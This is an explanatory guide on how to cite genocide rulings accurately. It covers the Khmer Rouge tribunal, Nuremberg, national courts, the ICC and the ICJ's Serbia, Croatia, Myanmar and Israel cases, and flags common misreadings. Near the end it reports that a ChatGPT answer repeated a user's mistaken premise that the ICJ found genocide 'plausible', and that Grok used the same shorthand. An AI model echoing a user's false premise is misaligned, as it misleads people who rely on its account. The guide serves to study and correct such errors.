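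According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on the ECCC* (2022), the court decided only one genocide charge on appeal, Khieu Samphan's. It upheld his conviction in September 2022. Nuon Chea died in 2019 before the court decided his appeal, so the finding of genocide against the Cham rests on the trial judgment alone.

Most of the dead belonged to the Khmer majority. The Khmer Rouge killed many of them as supposed political or class enemies, whom the Convention does not protect, and many others died of hunger, disease and overwork. *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan (ECCC Sup. Ct. Chamber)* lists genocide charges only for the Cham and the Vietnamese, separately from the party's internal purges and the crimes at its security centres and worksites. The court therefore never acquitted anyone of genocide against the Khmers, and convicted the leaders of crimes against humanity instead.

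Some scholars argue that the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Khmers, because they tried to destroy part of their own national group. A model can report that argument or use "the Cambodian genocide" as an everyday name, but it shouldn't cite the tribunal as support for either.

### Nuremberg

The Allies' International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg convicted nobody of genocide. Its founding charter did not list genocide as a crime, and the Genocide Convention was not adopted until 1948. In the indictment of October 1945, prosecutors did accuse the defendants of "deliberate and systematic genocide" against racial, national and religious groups, including Jews, Poles and Gypsies, but they made the accusation under war crimes. In their 1946 judgment, the judges described the persecution and murder of the Jews at length without using the word "genocide", and convicted defendants of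 war crimes and crimes against humanity.

A model that called an event genocide only if an international court had convicted someone of genocide for it would have to leave out the Holocaust. That is a good reason to reject the rule, because the Convention's drafters had the Holocaust in mind. National courts came closer to a genocide conviction. In 1961 an Israeli court convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, of "crimes against the Jewish people", an offence Israel had modelled on the Convention's definition.

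### Convictions in national courts

Only national courts have so far convicted anyone of genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. The armed group Islamic State began killing and enslaving Yazidis on a large scale in August 2014. In November 2021 a court in Frankfurt convicted an Iraqi member of the group of genocide and sentenced him to life in prison. The man, known as Taha Al-J. under German privacy rules, had enslaved a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter, and the girl died after he chained her up outside in extreme heat. In February 2025 a court in Stockholm convicted a Swedish woman, Lina Ishaq, of genocide for holding Yazidi women and children as slaves in Syria.

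The Frankfurt case involved a single death, but the judges could still convict because they found that the defendant acted with intent to destroy the Yazidis. The ruling is a genocide conviction, although a model might not classify it as one because of the small number of victims. It doesn't decide who was responsible for the thousands of other killings.

A national court can also find that genocide occurred without convicting the defendant. In May 2013, judges in Guatemala convicted the former military ruler Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide against the Ixil, a Maya people, but the Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later. He died during a second trial in 2018. In September of that year, another court found that the army had committed genocide against the Ixil but acquitted the remaining defendant, Ríos Montt's former intelligence chief. A model that checks only for standing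 convictions would miss this finding.

### An arrest warrant is a charge

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals, had convicted nobody of genocide by the end of 2025. Its best-known genocide case is against Omar al-Bashir, over crimes alleged in the Darfur region of Sudan. In March 2009, when Bashir was president of Sudan, the judges issued a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity but left out genocide. The appeals judges ruled that the first judges had demanded too much proof for that stage, and a second warrant in July 2010 added three counts of genocide, against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples.

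ICC judges need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, after a trial in which the defence can challenge the evidence. By the end of 2025, Sudan had not handed over al-Bashir, so his trial had not begun. The ICC had charged him with genocide but had not found that he committed it.

The crimes listed in a warrant also matter. The warrants that the ICC issued in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, allege war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza, but not genocide. The militia leader Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, whom the ICC convicted in October 2025 of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur, had not faced a genocide charge either.

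### Rulings and popular labels compared

| Event | Court | Victims and places covered | Popular label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica, 1995 | ICTY and IRMCT | Bosnian Muslims of Srebrenica | "Srebrenica genocide"; also "Bosnian genocide", which can mean the whole war |
| Doboj region, 1992 | German courts | Muslims of the Doboj region, under a wider definition | "Bosnian genocide" |
| Rwanda, 1994 | ICTR | Tutsi throughout Rwanda | "Rwandan genocide", which often includes murdered Hutus |
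| Cambodia, 1975–1979 | ECCC | Vietnamese (upheld on appeal) and Cham (trial judgment only) | "Cambodian genocide", usually meaning all victims |
| Nazi murder of the Jews | Nuremberg tribunal | No genocide convictions; war crimes and crimes against humanity | "The Holocaust" |
| Islamic State's crimes against the Yazidis | German and Swedish courts | Yazidis whom individual defendants enslaved or killed | "Yazidi genocide" |
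| Darfur, from 2003 | ICC | Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa; a charge, with no conviction | "Darfur genocide" |

### Two constructed errors

Suppose a model writes, "The Khmer Rouge tribunal ruled that the killing of nearly two million Cambodians was genocide." This overstates the convictions, because most of those victims were Khmers, whom the genocide charges did not cover. A correct version would be, "The Khmer Rouge tribunal convicted two leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese, and one of them also of genocide against the Cham. It also convicted both of crimes against humanity."

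Suppose a model writes, "Appeals judges overturned General Krstić's genocide conviction in 2004." This understates the outcome, and a reader could think the judges doubted that genocide took place. A correct version would be "In 2004 appeals judges unanimously found that genocide took place at Srebrenica, and convicted General Krstić of aiding and abetting it rather than committing it."

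## What does an ICJ judgment against a state settle?

The ICJ has decided three disputes about genocide on the merits, meaning on the full evidence. It ruled on Srebrenica in 2007, rejected the accusations Croatia and Serbia had made against each other in 2015, and ruled on Myanmar in 2026. To cite any of these judgments accurately, a model has to distinguish whether the perpetrators meant to destroy a group from whether the state is responsible for what they did.

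### Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia (2007)

The Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide but doesn't expressly forbid them to commit it. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, the judges held that the ban follows from the duty to prevent, because it would be paradoxical if a state had to prevent genocide but could commit it through its own organs. They also pointed out that Article IX refers to a state's responsibility "for genocide", not only for failing to prevent or punish it. A state can therefore breach the Convention in several ways, and a finding on one doesn't decide the others.

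The judges ruled that the Srebrenica killings were genocide, then had to decide whether Serbia had committed them. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. But the army was not part of the Serbian state, nor dependent enough on Serbia to be treated as part of it. The evidence also didn't show that Serbia had directed the massacre or had effective control over it. The judges also rejected the charge of complicity, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders knew of the intent to destroy the group while they were still sending aid.

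Failure to prevent is easier to prove. A state breaches its duty to prevent genocide if it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk and didn't use its influence over the likely perpetrators. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and could not show that it had tried to stop them. According to the press release for the ICJ's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), Serbia also breached its duty to punish genocide by failing to co-operate fully with the ICTY, in particular by not handing over Ratko Mladić.

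Bosnia received no compensation, because the judges could not conclude that Serbian pressure would have averted the massacre. The Court addressed its judgment to Serbia alone, although Serbia and Montenegro were a single state in 1995. Montenegro had not accepted its jurisdiction, so a model can't infer anything about Montenegro's responsibility from the ruling.

### Croatia v. Serbia (2015)

Croatia accused Serbia of genocide against Croats in the war that followed Croatia's declaration of independence in 1991. Serbia replied with a counter-claim about Operation Storm, the offensive of August 1995 in which Croatia retook the Krajina, a region controlled by rebel Serbs. *ICJ Delivers Decision on the Application of the Genocide Convention* (American Society of International Law, 2015) reports that the court found forces on each side had committed acts listed in the Convention, but neither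 state had proved that the other's forces meant to destroy a group.

The judges concluded that the Serb forces aimed to drive Croats out of areas that were to become Serb. They noted that these forces often had large numbers of Croats in their power and expelled them rather than killing them. Croatia had "failed to substantiate its allegation", as ASIL quotes the judgment, and Serbia had "not proved" its own. The judgment is final and binding on the two states, according to the press release for the ICJ's *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), but it is not a finding that either army behaved lawfully.

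### How judges infer intent from conduct

Governments seldom write down a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer the intent from what soldiers and officials did. They may do so only if an intent to destroy the group is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn", a formula from the 2015 judgment that Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) quotes. Lawyers call this the only-reasonable-inference test. In outline, it works like this:

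1. The judges establish the facts. Because the accusation is so grave, the evidence must be "fully conclusive". The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), considers this practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.
2. They look for direct evidence of intent, such as an official plan. If there is none, they examine the pattern of conduct, including its scale, its methods and the choice of victims.
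3. They ask what else could explain the pattern. The perpetrators may have wanted to defeat an insurgency, drive a population out or punish it.
4. They compare each explanation with the whole pattern. A plan to expel people may explain why soldiers burned houses but not why they killed infants.
5. If an explanation that doesn't involve destroying the group is still reasonable, the claim fails, even if the judges think genocide more likely. If no such explanation is left, the claimant has proved intent.

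Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether an alternative explanation is reasonable. It must be more than imaginable to defeat the claim, but it doesn't have to be the best explanation. Judges can therefore agree on the rule and the facts and still reach opposite conclusions, as they did over Myanmar.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar (2026)

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people in Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked at least 30 security posts. Myanmar's forces began what they called clearance operations the same day. The Gambia, which the violence had not affected, took Myanmar to the ICJ in 2019.

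The Court's finding of genocide covers only northern Rakhine State and the operations of 2017, according to its public statement, quoted by Hanson (2026) in *World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention*. *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Aceris Law, reports that about 815,000 Rohingya lived there beforehand. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and soldiers and others destroyed all or part of some 392 villages. The judges considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths supported by the evidence but did not determine a total, so a model shouldn't present 10,000 as the Court's own count.

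The Gambia alleged four of the Convention's five acts. Another law firm's summary, Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), explains that the Court found three of them proven: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. The Gambia did not conclusively prove the fourth, inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy the group.

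An unofficial online guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, gives the votes on the main questions:

| Question | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to punish genocide? | Yes | 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws that the Convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
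| Did it directly and publicly incite private individuals to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

Even careful organisations can date the genocide too broadly. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) places it in the "2016-2017" operations. ARSA had also attacked security forces in October 2016, and the army had responded, but the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) finds that the genocide took place in 2017. It treats earlier military operations as part of the context from which the judges inferred intent.

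### Why nine judges found intent and six did not

The judges grouped the evidence of intent under four headings. The first, general context, included discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement. The second, selective targeting, covered attacks on Rohingya villages and the organised resettlement of other communities on Rohingya land. The third covered sexual violence and the targeting of children, as acts that attack the foundations of a group. The fourth was how systematic and extensive the violence was.

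Myanmar argued that its army had been fighting terrorists. The judges accepted that ARSA had carried out attacks and that there was credible evidence of its violence against civilians. But the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said the execution of men and boys, widespread rape, attacks on babies and the methodical burning of villages were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, quotes him.

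The majority also rejected the explanation that the army wanted to punish the Rohingya. The violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population", Iwasawa said, as quoted by CNN's Regan in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*. Displacement was the most serious alternative explanation, because Croatia's claim had failed on that ground in 2015 and most of the Rohingya in the area did leave. The majority rejected it too. One fact against it is that soldiers attacked people who were already fleeing, which is hard to explain if the army only wanted them to leave.

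The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. According to the online guide, they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation, so The Gambia had not proved genocide. A model that cited the dissent as evidence that the massacres didn't happen would be misusing it. Calling the ruling provisional because the vote was close would be equally misleading. A judgment passed by nine votes has the same legal force as one passed by fifteen, and no state can appeal. The losing state can ask the Court to revise a judgment only if facts emerge that it could not have known at the time.

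### Evidence from UN investigators

In 2007 the ICJ could draw on years of trials at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). It had no comparable record for Myanmar and relied partly on two UN bodies, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for use in court.

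The fact-finding mission had used "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard of proof than the Court's. Milanovic reports that the judges saw this as a reason for some caution but considered the mission's methods rigorous, and its reports on the whole more credible than similar material in earlier cases. They gave considerable weight to the IIMM, which gathers evidence with the criminal standard in mind. The IIMM's page on the case, *ICJ*, makes the same point. The mechanism had supplied both states with 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports, six of which the judges singled out. It has an interest in publicising this, but Milanovic's independent account supports it.

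In January 2026, the judges also heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar. They used the UN mission's reports as evidence and then decided the legal question themselves, on a stricter standard. A model that writes "the ICJ confirmed the UN mission's conclusion" leaves out this important step.

### Hate speech without incitement

Myanmar's military had organised a network of Facebook accounts that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and the judges took this into account in assessing intent. But they voted 14 to one to reject The Gambia's further claim that Myanmar had breached the Convention's ban on direct and public incitement.

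A model can easily merge these findings into a false sentence such as "The ICJ ruled that the army incited genocide on Facebook". Each half resembles something in the judgment, but the same evidence can help prove what an army intended without proving that it publicly called on civilians to destroy a group.

### What the Court ordered

Myanmar must investigate everyone reasonably suspected of genocide and prosecute them if the evidence warrants it. It must also bring its laws into line with the Convention and give assurances that it won't repeat the violations. It must let displaced Rohingya return safely and voluntarily, restore or replace their property, and pay compensation where that isn't enough. The Court left the amount for a later phase and gave Myanmar two years to report. It also found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence, which an interim order of January 2020 had required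 it to do.

These orders go much further than those of 2007, and a state that suffered no injury itself obtained them for the victims. It is unclear whether Myanmar will comply. The ICJ cannot enforce its decisions, though the UN Security Council could act on them. Myanmar had denied genocide throughout the case, and its military-backed government had not yet responded when WGCU updated its report on the day of the ruling.

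### What the judgment kept and what it changed

The Court kept its two demanding rules on proof: the requirement of "fully conclusive" evidence and the only-reasonable-inference test. According to Milanovic, Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited the Court to reconsider the standard of proof.

The judges did clarify that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims, as the Mail & Guardian explains, so a state can't escape a finding of genocide merely by showing that it also had a military objective. A second aim defeats the claim only if it can reasonably explain the conduct without an intent to destroy the group. The Court also ruled that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war permitted it. Whether soldiers obeyed those laws may still be relevant to their intent.

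Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. In May 2026 the commentator in Opinio Juris predicted that a finding against Myanmar would be a "genuine jurisprudential rupture", because the Court had until then held a state responsible only for failing to prevent and punish genocide, not for committing it. The commentator also cautioned that the Court's rules on proof were designed to make findings of genocide rare. Milanovic considers much of the reasoning orthodox and welcomes the clarification on the laws of war. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the Court's new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and won't necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection.

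Their worry has some basis. Croatia's claim failed because the Court found that the aim was forced displacement, whereas in the Myanmar case forced displacement was one of the factors relevant to inferring an intent to destroy. But the Court had already accepted in 2007 that ethnic cleansing can be evidence of that intent, so judges may be drawing the inference more readily under the same rule. One judgment, decided by nine votes to six, is not enough to show whether they are.

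### Why it decides no other case

Most of the speculation about the Myanmar ruling concerns its effect on South Africa's pending case against Israel. Antonia Mulvey, who runs the human rights group Legal Action Worldwide, told NPR that the ruling would influence future cases on intent and state responsibility, but that judges must decide each case on its own evidence. *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, a report by the Jewish news agency JNS, also says the ruling could inform how the Court assesses intent in the case against Israel.

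The point about mixed motives could help South Africa, since Israel's defence is that its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups. But Milanovic points out that Myanmar's soldiers mostly killed people already in their power, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting itself. The judges in the Israeli case will have to decide what attacks during combat show about intent, a question that mattered much less in the Myanmar case. The bench will also differ, because two of the fifteen judges were appointed for the Myanmar case alone and the UN elects a third of the permanent judges every three years.

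Under the Court's Statute, the judgment binds only The Gambia and Myanmar, and only in this case. The eleven states that intervened must also accept the Court's interpretation of the Convention. Mulvey reportedly also said that the judgment binds every state that has ratified the Convention, which is too broad. She may have been referring to the duty to prevent genocide, which all other parties to the Convention still have. Lawyers everywhere will cite the Court's reasoning, but a precedent on how to assess evidence is not evidence about a different war.

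### "Responsible", "guilty" and "cleared"

"The court finds that Serbia has not committed genocide," Rosalyn Higgins, then the ICJ's president, announced in 2007. The Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide and for failing to co-operate with the ICTY. At least one online article nevertheless claims that the ICJ held Serbia "responsible" for the genocide itself. This wording may come from shortening an accurate sentence. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) adds in the rest of its title that Serbia was not liable for committing genocide. Dropping that part and shortening "breaches of the Genocide Convention" to "genocide" reverses the main finding.

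Headlines can also mislead in Serbia's favour. Higgins's statement comes from Dawn's *ICJ clears Serbia of genocide* (2007), a newspaper report that mentions the failure to prevent genocide in its first sentence but not in its title. JURIST's *ICJ* (2007) put both findings in its headline but called Serbia "not guilty", and CNN's headline in 2026 called Myanmar "guilty", although both terms belong to criminal trials. A model that retrieves only titles and short excerpts could repeat any of these errors.

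In the Myanmar case, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide through its own forces and had also failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks. A model that draws heavily on the Serbian case might confuse the two duties and understate the ruling by reporting only the failure to prevent.

### What a model can infer

A language model can state without hedging that the ICJ, in its 2026 judgment, found Myanmar responsible for committing genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State in 2017. If a user asks whether those events were legally genocide, the model can reasonably defer to the Court and add that six judges dissented on intent. The judgment doesn't establish that any particular general is guilty, since the Court ordered investigations and convicted nobody. It also doesn't settle whether Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya before 2017, or in other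 parts of the country, was genocide.

A finding that a state failed to prevent genocide implies that genocide took place, because the ICJ treats the duty to prevent genocide as breached only if someone goes on to commit it. The finding doesn't show who the perpetrators were working for. For example, a language model would be correct to answer, "The ICJ ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide and that Serbia failed to prevent it, but not that Serbia committed it."

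A judgment that rejects a genocide claim supports the weakest inferences. An answer stating that the ICJ ruled in 2015 that Croatia had not proved genocide would be accurate, but one stating that the Court ruled that Serb forces committed no crimes in Croatia would be false. The Court found that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured Croats, and it had no power to decide whether these acts were crimes other than genocide.

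## What did the ICJ mean by "plausible" in its interim orders?

Because a genocide case at the ICJ takes years and people can suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, the Court can order provisional measures to protect the rights at stake until its final judgment. It did so in South Africa's case against Israel in January, March and May 2024. In the January order, it described some of the rights that South Africa claimed as "plausible". This was not a finding that genocide was plausible, though journalists, campaigners and language models have often presented it as one.

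### Four conditions for an interim order

The ICJ's *Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) lists what the judges must find before they order anything:

1. The Court appears to have jurisdiction. The judges found that South Africa and Israel disagreed about whether Israel was breaching the Genocide Convention, and that at least some of the alleged acts appeared capable of falling under it.
2. The rights that the applicant wants to protect are at least plausible. The judges don't have to decide definitively whether those rights exist.
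3. The measures have a link to those rights. An order to let food into Gaza, for example, helps protect Palestinians from living conditions that could destroy them as a group.
4. The matter is urgent, because there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final judgment.

None of these conditions requires proof that anyone committed genocide. The judges wrote that they could not make definitive findings of fact at this stage and that their order did not prejudge the merits. The order still binds Israel, although its measures are "provisional", meaning temporary.

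### The key passage of January 2024

South Africa filed its case on 29 December 2023, and the Court made its order four weeks later, after two days of hearings. The judges began with the evidence, citing UN figures of 25,700 Palestinians killed and about 1.7 million displaced, but noted that nobody could verify them independently. They also quoted three Israeli leaders. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, had announced a "complete siege" and said Israel was fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog had held an "entire nation" responsible, though he also said Israel was following international law. Israel Katz, then the energy minister, had ordered all civilians in Gaza to leave and written that "they" would get no water "until they leave the world".

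The judges found these facts enough to conclude that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible. They named "the right of the Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from acts of genocide" and from related acts that the Convention forbids, such as incitement. They also named South Africa's right to seek Israel's compliance with the Convention.

In the interim orders, "plausible" describes the rights at issue, not the accusation. In ordinary English, the word more often describes a story that sounds true. The barrister Brian Doctor opens his article on the ruling (Doctor, 2024) with a dictionary definition in this sense, "having an appearance or show of truth". The Court uses the word more technically. Its former judge Christopher Greenwood explained in an earlier case that a right is plausible if there is "a realistic prospect" that the Court will eventually find that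 it exists and applies.

The judges then found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to these rights. By fifteen votes to two, they told Israel to do everything in its power to prevent the acts listed in the Convention, to ensure that its army didn't commit them, to preserve evidence and to report back within a month. By sixteen votes to one, they told it to prevent and punish incitement to genocide and to enable humanitarian aid. Even Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had appointed for this case, voted for those last two measures. South Africa's first request was that Israel suspend its military operations, but the Court did not order this. Just Security's *Between Rhetoric and Effects* notes that both governments welcomed parts of the result.

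### What the March and May orders added

The later orders gave Israel further duties without adding any finding about genocide. The ICJ's *The Court indicates additional provisional measures* (2024) quotes the judges as writing that, by 28 March, Palestinians in Gaza were "no longer facing only a risk of famine". The judges unanimously ordered Israel to ensure, together with the UN, that aid reached people throughout Gaza "at scale" (ICJ, 2024). They also ordered Israel to ensure that its army did not violate Palestinians' rights under the Convention, including by blocking aid.

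In May, Israel began a ground offensive in Rafah, in the south of Gaza, and about 800,000 people left the area within two weeks. The ICJ's *Order of 24 May 2024* (2024) required Israel to stop its "military offensive, and any other action in the Rafah Governorate, which may inflict" living conditions that could physically destroy the Palestinians in Gaza, wholly or partly. Lawyers can read this as an order to stop the offensive outright, or to stop only operations that might have that effect. Either way, a model should not call it a ceasefire order for Gaza, because it covered only Rafah. South Africa had asked the Court to make Israel withdraw from all of Gaza. The judges also told Israel to keep the Rafah crossing open for aid and to admit investigators with a UN mandate.

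In both orders the judges saw no reason to revisit their January conclusion about plausible rights. They also did not decide whether Israel had complied with the earlier measures. Abels and Czopek report that Israel ignored several of them. In The New Arab's *What the Myanmar genocide ruling at the ICJ means*, Diana Buttu, a lawyer and former spokesperson for the Palestinian Authority, argues that this noncompliance points to genocidal intent. A model can attribute that argument to her, but the Court has not adopted it.

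### Donoghue's correction

Joan Donoghue, the Court's president when it made the January order, tried to correct the "plausible genocide" reading in a BBC interview on 25 April 2024, shortly after she retired. Asked whether the Court had decided that there was a plausible case of genocide, she said that the test was about the rights South Africa asserted and that the Court "didn't decide that the claim of genocide was plausible", according to JNS's *Former top Hague judge*. The BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel* reports that she also pointed to the risk of irreparable harm to the Palestinians' right to protection from genocide.

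Her interview is good evidence of what the court meant because her account matches the wording of the order, but a retired president can't reinterpret an order on behalf of the other judges.

The Court found an imminent danger to the rights of Palestinians in Gaza and imposed binding duties on Israel, so it is also wrong to report that it found nothing of substance. The JC's *The Genocide Scholars Association’s Gaza statement twists law and facts* (2025) describes the order as making only the "self-evident point" that Palestinians, like everyone else, plausibly have rights, and it mistakenly cites the Geneva Convention instead of the Genocide Convention. The judges would not have needed casualty figures or ministers' speeches to make that point, and the Court doesn't order provisional measures for every group the Genocide Convention protects.

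### Did the judges assess the accusation?

Donoghue also said in the interview that the Court "looked at the facts as well", and lawyers disagree about what that implies. *Israel, South Africa and the Power of Genocide*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, argues that the plausibility test covers both the rights and their alleged breach, and cites the Court's earlier orders on Myanmar and Ukraine. Galand and Muller's *The ICJ’s Findings on Plausible Genocide in Gaza* (2024) also treats the January order as a finding that genocide was plausible. Law professor Frances Raday writes in *South Africa vs Israel* that the Court found Israel's actions "plausibly genocidal", though on a low standard of evidence.

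It is reasonable to argue that the plausibility finding depended on the facts in Gaza as well as on the law. The Convention protects Palestinians whatever those facts are, yet the judges wrote that the facts made the rights plausible. The ICJ's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) lists the relevance of conduct to the plausibility finding among the headings of a declaration by Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted with the majority. Israel's own lawyers had told the Court that declaring the rights plausible was not enough, and that it must also consider the facts and whether a breach was possible.

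Not all of the fifteen judges who supported the main measures thought that genocide was plausible. Georg Nolte wrote that he did not find it plausible that Israel was conducting its military operation with genocidal intent. He wrote that he voted for the measures because statements by Israeli officials created a "real and imminent risk" to the Palestinians' rights (quoted in Karnavas, 2024, *My Take on the ICJ's South Africa v. Israel Order*). Karnavas, a lawyer, also supported the measures but predicted that the Court would not find genocide in the end.

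Julia Sebutinde, who voted against all six measures, saw no sign of genocidal intent. Justia Verdict's *The World Court Lacks Any Plausible Basis for Directing Provisional Measures* (2024) agrees and argues that without such intent the claims were not even plausible. A model can report her view but should identify it as a dissent.

The dispute arises partly because the plausibility standard is unclear. Galand and Muller list several judges who have complained about it. Abdul Koroma objected in an earlier case that nobody could tell whether it applied to legal rights, to facts or to both. Nolte wrote in January 2024 that the Court's case law was still "not entirely clear".

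The text supports at most the conclusion that the judges looked at evidence and found enough to justify protection. They did not specify whether the evidence pointed to genocide, to incitement or to a failure to prevent either. "The ICJ found genocide plausible" is therefore some lawyers' interpretation of the order, and a model that uses the phrase should attribute it to them, not to the Court.

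### What happened after other interim orders

The Court has also ordered provisional measures in three other cases under the Genocide Convention, and they have turned out very differently.

| Case | First interim order | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia | 1993 | Serbia failed to prevent genocide but did not commit it (2007) |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | January 2020 | Myanmar committed genocide |
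| Ukraine v. Russia | March 2022 | No jurisdiction over the invasion (2024); the rest undecided |
| South Africa v. Israel | January 2024 | Undecided |

The Myanmar order of 23 January 2020, issued almost seven years before the final judgment, rested on stronger evidence of intent than the Gaza order. Galand and Muller point out that the judges relied heavily on the UN fact-finding mission, which had already concluded on "reasonable grounds" that there were factors from which to infer genocidal intent. No comparable UN investigation had reported on Gaza by January 2024.

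Myanmar's lawyer, William Schabas, argued in 2020 that such a grave accusation required a stricter plausibility test. Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar had appointed, wondered whether the gravity was instead a reason for a less strict test, since provisional measures exist to protect people. He voted for the order. At the end of the case, the Court applied a much stricter test and found genocide, though six judges considered the proof of intent insufficient. A language model would still have been wrong to report in 2020 that the ICJ had found genocide in Myanmar.

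Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 by claiming that Ukraine was committing genocide in its own eastern regions. Ukraine called the claim false and asked the Court to declare that there was no such genocide. On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The right it found plausible was Ukraine's right not to be invaded on the pretext of stopping a genocide. If "plausible" in an ICJ order always meant that genocide was plausible, this order would have supported Russia's accusation.

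The Ukrainian case also shows why the severity of an order should not be treated as a measure of the evidence for genocide. TRANSCEND (2024) published an article criticizing the Court for ordering an immediate ceasefire in Ukraine but not in Gaza. But Ukraine had not accused Russia of genocide in that case. In February 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's complaint about the invasion, so it never reached a judgment on the merits about the right it had protected in 2022.

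The January order did not lead to genocide charges at the International Criminal Court either. In April 2024, Galand and Muller suggested that the court's prosecutor could take the ICJ's use of the Israeli leaders' statements into account when considering arrest warrants for incitement to genocide. The warrants issued for Netanyahu and Gallant that November did not include that charge.

### From headlines to model answers

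Some early reports were accurate. Business Recorder's *World Court orders Israel to prevent acts of genocide* reported that "some rights" were plausible. DispatchLIVE's *ICJ finds SA's case on Palestinian rights was plausible* (2024), published the day after the order, applied the word to South Africa's case in its headline, although the article itself refers to rights.

The Critic, a magazine that rejects the "plausible genocide" reading, lists the American broadcaster NPR, a British MP and the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese among those who repeated it. The BBC acknowledges in a Pidgin-language explainer, *Wetin di ICJ ruling mean for di South Africa genocide case*, that the reading had reached UN press releases, campaign groups and the media, including the BBC. Its publicity for the Donoghue interview, *Joan Donoghue* (2024), said the Court had found "a plausible case for Israel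 to answer". Snopes correctly rejects the claim that the ICJ ruled that Israel committed genocide, but its fact check still refers to "plausible claims of possible genocidal acts".

The phrase kept spreading after Donoghue's correction. In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars adopted a resolution on Gaza. As quoted by The JC, the resolution states that the Court found it "plausible that Israel is committing genocide".

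A ChatGPT answer recorded by Fair Observer shows how a model can repeat the phrase from a user's question. Just after the January order, a writer asked ChatGPT what "plausible" meant in practical and legal terms. His question quoted the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that the Court had ruled South Africa's claim of genocide "indeed plausible". ChatGPT replied that the Court had found the claim "indeed plausible", but correctly added that the judges had not decided whether Israel had violated the Convention.

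When the writer asked for a definition, ChatGPT said that a plausible claim has a reasonable basis and is "not frivolous or vexatious". The Court's order contains no such test. Because the writer's question already contained the misreading, the exchange is good evidence that ChatGPT would repeat a user's premise, but weak evidence of how it would have answered a neutral question. In August 2025, Grok used the same shorthand when it referred to "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide", although nobody has shown where Grok got it.

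### A sentence to use instead

A model can avoid the problem by leaving out the word "plausible": "The ICJ has ordered Israel to protect Palestinians in Gaza from genocide while the case continues, but it has not decided whether Israel has committed genocide."

If the user asks about the word itself, a model could answer, "The Court found that Palestinians in Gaza have a plausible right to protection from genocide and that this right was at real and imminent risk." Both sentences will need checking against any newer ruling, though The New Arab doesn't expect a final judgment before 2029 or 2030.

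## Does a missing or pending ruling show that no genocide occurred?

A missing court ruling is usually very weak evidence that an event was not genocide, because most genocides would go years without a ruling, and some would never get one. Models still sometimes treat it as decisive, as in some of the answers about eastern Zaire that Ulloa and colleagues collected.

### The argument, premise by premise

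1. No court has ruled that the event was genocide.
2. If it had been genocide, a court would have ruled so by now.
3. Therefore, it was not genocide.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But a model can easily be wrong that no court has ruled. If it accounts only for the ICJ, it will miss rulings by national courts, such as the one in Frankfurt that convicted a man of genocide against the Yazidis. Its training text may also be older than the ruling.

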